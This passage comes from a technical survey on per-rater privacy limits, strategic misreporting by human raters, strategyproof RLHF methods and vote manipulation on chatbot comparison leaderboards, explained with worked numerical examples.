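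More generally, if two camps hold opposite and consistent views, the test passes only when the minority is smaller than about 11% of raters. A developer therefore gets either no model or a model trained only on the majority. The majority is counted by rater, so prolific raters have no advantage, but a minority of 10% has no influence. Under user-wise DP-SGD, that minority would keep its 10% weight, apart from distortion from clipping.

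In a model with many features, disagreement on one point might not be enough to make a rater an outlier. Suppose again that each gradient has length 1, but two raters' stable tastes now point in opposite directions. After 25 labels each, their average gradients are typically 0.35 apart, compared with 0.28 for like-minded raters. If τ is 0.28, the removal step allows distances of up to 0.56, so both raters stay. After 400 labels each, the distances are 0.21 for the opposed raters and 0.07 for like-minded ones. The limit is now about 0.14, so the algorithm drops whichever rater is in the minority. It starts doing so at roughly 150 labels per rater. As raters give more labels, the method needs less noise but more reliably excludes people with consistent minority tastes.

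As with clipping, the harm is greater for questions of taste than for questions of fact. Developers should at least count how many raters the algorithm removes and check whether it keeps removing the same ones. The privacy guarantee does not cover these counts, so publishing them would require additional noise.

### Later work

The public record lists only one version of AUP-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues' original from February 2025. Later research has extended private learning from comparisons, but mostly without using both a reward model and real raters.

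Cai, Chakraborty and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse example-level privacy, which they call edge DP, and user-level privacy, which they call individual DP, in one framework. They describe their paper as the first to analyse both for ranking. One motivating example is a survey in which 98 students compared statements about immigration, where a student's complete answers would reveal much more than any one of them.

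Cai and colleagues' main estimator fits a Bradley-Terry-Luce model after adding a penalty on large scores and one random term per item. Ordinary fitting matches each item's expected number of wins to its actual number, and the random term shifts the number to be matched up or down. Under edge DP at ε = 1, the average size of this shift is a little over eight wins. The estimator also satisfies individual DP with different settings for the noise and the penalty. They prove that, under either definition, its error shrinks as fast as any private method's can. They prove a similar result for a simpler method, which adds noise to each item's number of wins and sorts the items by the noisy totals.

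These results apply to a fixed list of items, such as chatbots on a leaderboard. They do not carry over directly to a reward model, which needs features because it has to score responses that nobody has compared.

*Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds statistical inference for rankings but returns to edge DP. It protects each pair of items, together with everything recorded about their comparison, as one unit. The guarantee hides whether anyone compared the two items and which one won. If a rater judged 400 different pairs, each pair would still be protected separately.

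*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies language models. It applies privacy only to the reward model and derives the final system from it, as Zhang and colleagues did. Anything computed from a private reward model is equally private, provided that later training does not use the labels again. Cho and Sun prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual statistical error, and that the sample size and the privacy level determine which term dominates. With Gemma-2B-IT and Anthropic's assistant comparisons, their method produced better-aligned models than existing private methods at every privacy level tested. Those comparisons carry no rater identifiers, so researchers cannot use them to measure how much performance is lost by protecting a real person's complete set of labels.

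## What each limit does to a rater who misreports

Raters who want the finished model to share their taste can misreport which response they prefer. They can also choose how many comparisons to judge and, on many platforms, which prompts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a paper on learning voting rules from data, treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels.

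### The reward for volume

Suppose one more person joins the 100 raters in the invented dataset and always votes for style B. Before that, the fitted lead of style A is 1.39 in the pooled data and −1.39 with a cap of 25 labels per rater. The table shows how much the new rater changes each lead.

| Labels from the newcomer | Shift towards B, pooled data | Shift towards B, cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|
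| 25 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.012 |
| 6,000 | 1.39 | 0.012 |

One person with 6,000 labels can cancel A's lead in the pooled data, and a per-example bound does not prevent this. If the developer clips each comparison's gradient at 0.5, it still takes 6,000 labels, because every gradient has length 0.5 when the lead is zero. Random flipping weakens everyone's labels equally, so 6,000 labels still cancel the lead on average.

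A per-rater cap removes the reward for volume, so the newcomer has no reason to continue after the 25th label. They can still choose which items to label and which response to favor in each.

### Exaggeration

Suppose a rater mildly prefers style A and would honestly choose it in 60% of comparisons. With a cap of 25 labels, honest labelling gives A about 15 votes and B about 10, a net gain of about 5 for A. If the rater chooses A every time, the net gain is 25.

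*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a general proof for a model in which the effect of pooled training is a weighted average of the effects that each rater's reported preferences would have alone. A rater who multiplies their true scores by a factor above 1, and labels accordingly, gets a better result than they would by labeling honestly, and the result keeps improving as the factor grows. For the rater who honestly chooses A 60% of the time, doubling the scores raises this to 69%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 88%. The proof covers every rater with a positive weight, so equal weights reduce what prolific raters can gain by exaggerating but do not remove the incentive.

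Raters can also gain by lying about something they don't care about. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two responses. Rater 1 values only feature 1 and rater 2 values only feature 2. Response a has 0.5 units of each feature, while response b has 0.75 units of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 0.75, so the system chooses a and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as rater 2 likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out. Response a now appears to be worth 0.5 and b 0.75, so the system chooses b. Rater 1 gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing.

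The raters have equal weight in this example, so a cap would not help. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost worthless for the group, even if every rater gives very many labels.

Clipping each rater's average gradient removes some of the incentive to exaggerate. In a model with one weight, a rater who chooses A in a fraction s of comparisons has an average gradient of length |p − s|, where p is the model's predicted probability of A. If the clipping limit C is 0.1 and training settles at p = 0.4, a rater who reports 60% has an average gradient of length 0.2, which is clipped to 0.1. Reporting 100% would give the same clipped gradient, so exaggerating gains the rater nothing. But if training settled at p = 0.55, the honest report would give a gradient of length 0.05, and exaggerating could raise it to 0.1. A smaller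 C leaves less room for exaggeration. As C shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the median of the raters' shares, which no rater can pull towards their own view by overstating it.

### Choosing which items to label

A capped rater can concentrate their labels on topics where they will change the result. Suppose the other raters have given 100 labels on each of 25 topics, 60 for A and 40 for B. A rater who casts one vote for B on each topic changes every result to 60 against 41, and A still wins them all. If the rater puts all 25 votes on one topic, B wins there by 65 to 60.

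The choice of prompts can affect the results even when every vote is honest. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied more than 100,000 public votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They found that adding honest votes on the kinds of prompts that suited a particular model could raise it by up to 15 places in a ranking of 55 models. As few as 500 added votes changed some models' ranks.

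A cap on labels per rater does not address this problem, but assigning comparisons at random prevents raters from choosing their items. Random assignment is impossible on sites where visitors write their own prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Lipschitz resilience, which limits how far one voter can move each score, also helps because it applies to every item separately.

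### A limit on the gain from lying

Differential privacy limits how much a rater can gain by any kind of misreport, including exaggeration and a clever choice of items. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, established this in 2007. Suppose training satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0, and the guarantee covers everything a rater reports. Let u(o) be the rater's utility from outcome o, and assume that it is never negative. Each outcome is at most e^ε times as likely after a lie as after an honest report, so

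E[u | lie] = Σ u(o) · Pr[o | lie] ≤ Σ u(o) · e^ε · Pr[o | truth] = e^ε · E[u | truth]

A misreport therefore raises expected utility by at most a factor of e^ε. The rater's utility function can have any shape, and the developer does not need to know it. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, also proves the converse. If the inequality holds for every non-negative utility function, the algorithm satisfies ε-DP, because setting utility to 1 for an event and 0 otherwise recovers the privacy definition. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) defines differential privacy by the utility inequality.

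The assumption that utility is never negative matters. Suppose a rater values one outcome at 1 and another at −1, and honest reporting makes the two equally likely. The expected utility of honesty is then zero, so no multiple of it can limit a positive gain from misreporting. If utility has a known range, the developer can avoid this problem by shifting and rescaling it to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a positive δ adds at most δ to the right-hand side.

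When utility lies between 0 and 1, the same inequality also applies to 1 − u, the amount by which the rater falls short of the best outcome. Combining the two inequalities gives a limit on the absolute gain:

E[u | lie] − E[u | truth] ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

The table shows both limits at ε = 0.01. Under a per-label guarantee, group privacy multiplies ε by the number of labels the rater can change.

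| Guarantee | ε for the whole rater | Largest relative gain | Largest absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per label, 400 labels | 4 | 54 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 per label, cap of 25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 for the whole rater | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The per-label limit barely constrains a rater who contributes 400 labels. It allows a lie to multiply their expected utility by as much as 54, which could raise it from 0.018 to almost 1. With the contribution cap, a lie can raise expected utility by at most 28%, and with a guarantee for the whole rater, by at most 1%.

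A rater who misreports replaces honest labels with false ones, which amounts to removing one rater and adding another. A guarantee of 0.01 that covers only adding or removing a rater therefore weakens to 0.02 here.

The strictest guarantee also makes the result less accurate. With 100 raters and a cap of 25, protecting each rater's labels as a group at ε = 0.01 would add noise averaging 100 percentage points to A's share of the labels, making the result useless. With 10,000 raters, the noise would average one point.

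### Why a small gain does not make honesty the best choice

The theorem limits how much a rater can gain by lying, but it doesn't rule out a gain. The rater who honestly chooses A 60% of the time still does slightly better by always choosing A, because noise hides their influence without reversing its direction.

It also means that raters lose almost nothing by lying or being careless. At ε = 0.01, a rater who always clicks the left response without reading loses at most 1% of the utility they would get from honest labelling. If reading takes effort, a self-interested rater has little reason to do it. Roth makes the same objection, that privacy makes every report nearly optimal, not only the honest one.

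Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, add that lying can be the best strategy whatever the others do, and that such lies can harm the result. In their example, a seller uses buyers' reports to set one price for everyone. Each buyer gains slightly by understating their valuation, and if all of them do so, the price can end up far too low.

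The same can happen with preference labels. Suppose 80 raters prefer B in 60% of their comparisons and 20 prefer A in 60% of theirs, with equal weight for every rater. If everyone is honest, support for A is 44%. If everyone exaggerates by always choosing the option they usually prefer, it is 20%. The privacy guarantee limits what each rater gains by exaggerating alone, but it does not prevent the distortion that results when everyone does it.

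Nissim and colleagues solve the problem with a lottery. With high probability, the system chooses the outcome with a differentially private method. With a small probability q, it ignores the reports, picks an outcome at random, and gives each person the option that is best for them according to their own report. Only an honest report guarantees a person their preferred option in that case. Honesty becomes strictly the best strategy if

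q × p × γ > 2ε

where γ is the smallest loss from a lie when a random outcome exposes it, and p is the smallest probability of drawing such an outcome.

One of their examples is a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each person values the programmes at 1, 2 and 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest loss from receiving the wrong programme is 1/3, and each pair of programmes has a 1/3 chance in the random draw. The condition then requires q to exceed 18ε, or 18% at ε = 0.01. With more people, the government can use a smaller ε and a smaller q, and the loss compared with the best outcome shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n people, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

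A developer could occasionally give each rater answers chosen using only that rater's own labels. This might motivate customers who use the product to label honestly, but it would give little incentive to paid annotators who never use it.

### Limits without noise

Caps and clipping without noise give no such theorem. Training without noise always produces the same model from the same data, so a lie can change the probability of an outcome from 0 to 1, and no factor e^ε can bound that change. With a cap of 100, the invented dataset has exactly 2,000 labels for each style. If one rater reverses a single label, B leads by 0.001. The model barely changes, but a rater who only wanted B to lead has fully succeeded.

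If a rater's utility changes gradually with the scores, a firm limit on how far the rater can move each final score also limits the gain from lying. Clipping limits a rater's influence only on a single training step, not on the finished neural network.

### Methods that reward honesty directly

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a strategyproof training method, meaning one in which no rater can do better by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the other raters report. The two existing methods they examined are not strategyproof. One maximises the raters' average utility and the other maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

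They then prove that with k raters, any exactly strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% for 100 raters. The proof treats training as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater does badly when all the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options does badly when everyone dislikes both.

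To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust each feature of its responses independently of the others. Raters then effectively vote on each feature separately, and a median discourages exaggeration. Suppose five raters assign style A leads of −2, −1, 0.4, 1 and 3. The median is 0.4 and the mean is 0.28. If the rater with a lead of 1 claims 10, the median stays at 0.4 but the mean rises to 2.08. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

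1. Fit a separate linear reward model to each rater's labels.
2. Work out the range of weights that is consistent with those labels.
3. Take the median of each weight across raters, for every combination of values within these ranges.
4. Score each possible policy (a way of choosing responses) by the worst of these medians, and select the policy with the best score.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fitted weights can change the median and let a rater gain by lying. This gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels per rater. It also depends on whether each rater's comparisons cover everything the system might do, since a lie could push the system towards any policy.

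The cost in accuracy, omitting constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy, is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The term √(d/k) arises because a median differs from a mean, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The term k√(d/n) comes from estimating every rater's weights separately, and it grows with the number of raters. With 100 raters, each would have to give 10,000 times as many labels to keep this term as small as it would be for a single rater. With ten weights and 400 labels from each of 100 raters, the term is about 16, far too large to guarantee anything. The formula is an upper bound, so the method may perform better in practice.

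Developers can also pay raters to report honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes payment rules in the style of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, which charge people for the effect of their reports on others. It also covers peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, so a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by guessing the common answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A rater who cares strongly about the outcome might also accept slightly lower pay to influence it.

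### People with several accounts

A cap applies to each account, so a person with j accounts can supply up to j times the cap. With a cap of 25, someone with 16 accounts can again supply 400 labels.

Per-rater bounds can even reduce the number of labels needed to manipulate the result through several accounts. In the invented dataset, a cap of 25 gives B a lead of 2,000 labels to 500. A supporter of A could cancel that lead with 60 accounts of 25 labels each, or 1,500 labels. With equal weight per rater, 60 accounts with one label each would be enough, because each account would count as much as a rater with 400 labels. Minimum-variance weights are less vulnerable because they give little weight to an account with one label. If the correlation between two labels from the same rater is 0.05, canceling the lead would take 527 such accounts.

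User-level privacy has the same weakness when one person has several accounts. Roth notes that k people who lie together can raise their expected utility by at most a factor of e^(kε), and the same bound applies to one person with k accounts. At ε = 0.01 per account, the limit on the relative gain, e^(kε) − 1, is 0.28 for 25 accounts and 54 for 400. These are the same limits that a per-label guarantee gives for 25 and 400 labels. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is for one person to open many accounts.

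### Vote limits on public comparison sites

Sites where the public compares chatbots have a strong reason to limit votes per person, since a high rank can attract customers and investors. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 study conducted with Chatbot Arena's developers, lists bot protection, detection of malicious users and rate limits among the site's existing defences. The developers were also adding login and reCAPTCHA, a test to screen out bots. The site also limited daily votes from each internet address, which is not quite a limit per person because people can share an address or use several. LMArena states in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) that it releases part of its data so that outsiders can audit the ranking.

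Researchers have tested manipulation on copies of past Chatbot Arena votes, not on the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site lacked bot protection and other defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that adding hundreds of votes to a dataset of about 1.7 million could improve a model's rank.

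Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about 10% of their dataset. Some models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. One account could cast 2,000 votes if the site had no limit, but a cap of 25 votes per account would raise the number of accounts needed to 80.

These numbers are hard to compare because the datasets differ greatly in size. The gaps between models also matter, because a model can pass several others with few votes if their scores are only slightly higher. Fleisig and colleagues found that the votes needed grow roughly in proportion to dataset size. On that basis, the 2,000 votes would become about 100,000 on LMArena's text ranking, which has more than five million. Their main results also assume that voters can tell which model wrote which response, although the site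 hides the names.

Their suggested defences include requiring voters to log in and verify their identity, and checking for accounts whose votes always help the same model. Verified accounts would force a manipulator to recruit other people instead of voting repeatedly. The checks would still miss a group that divides the votes among its members, or a voter who is only sometimes dishonest.
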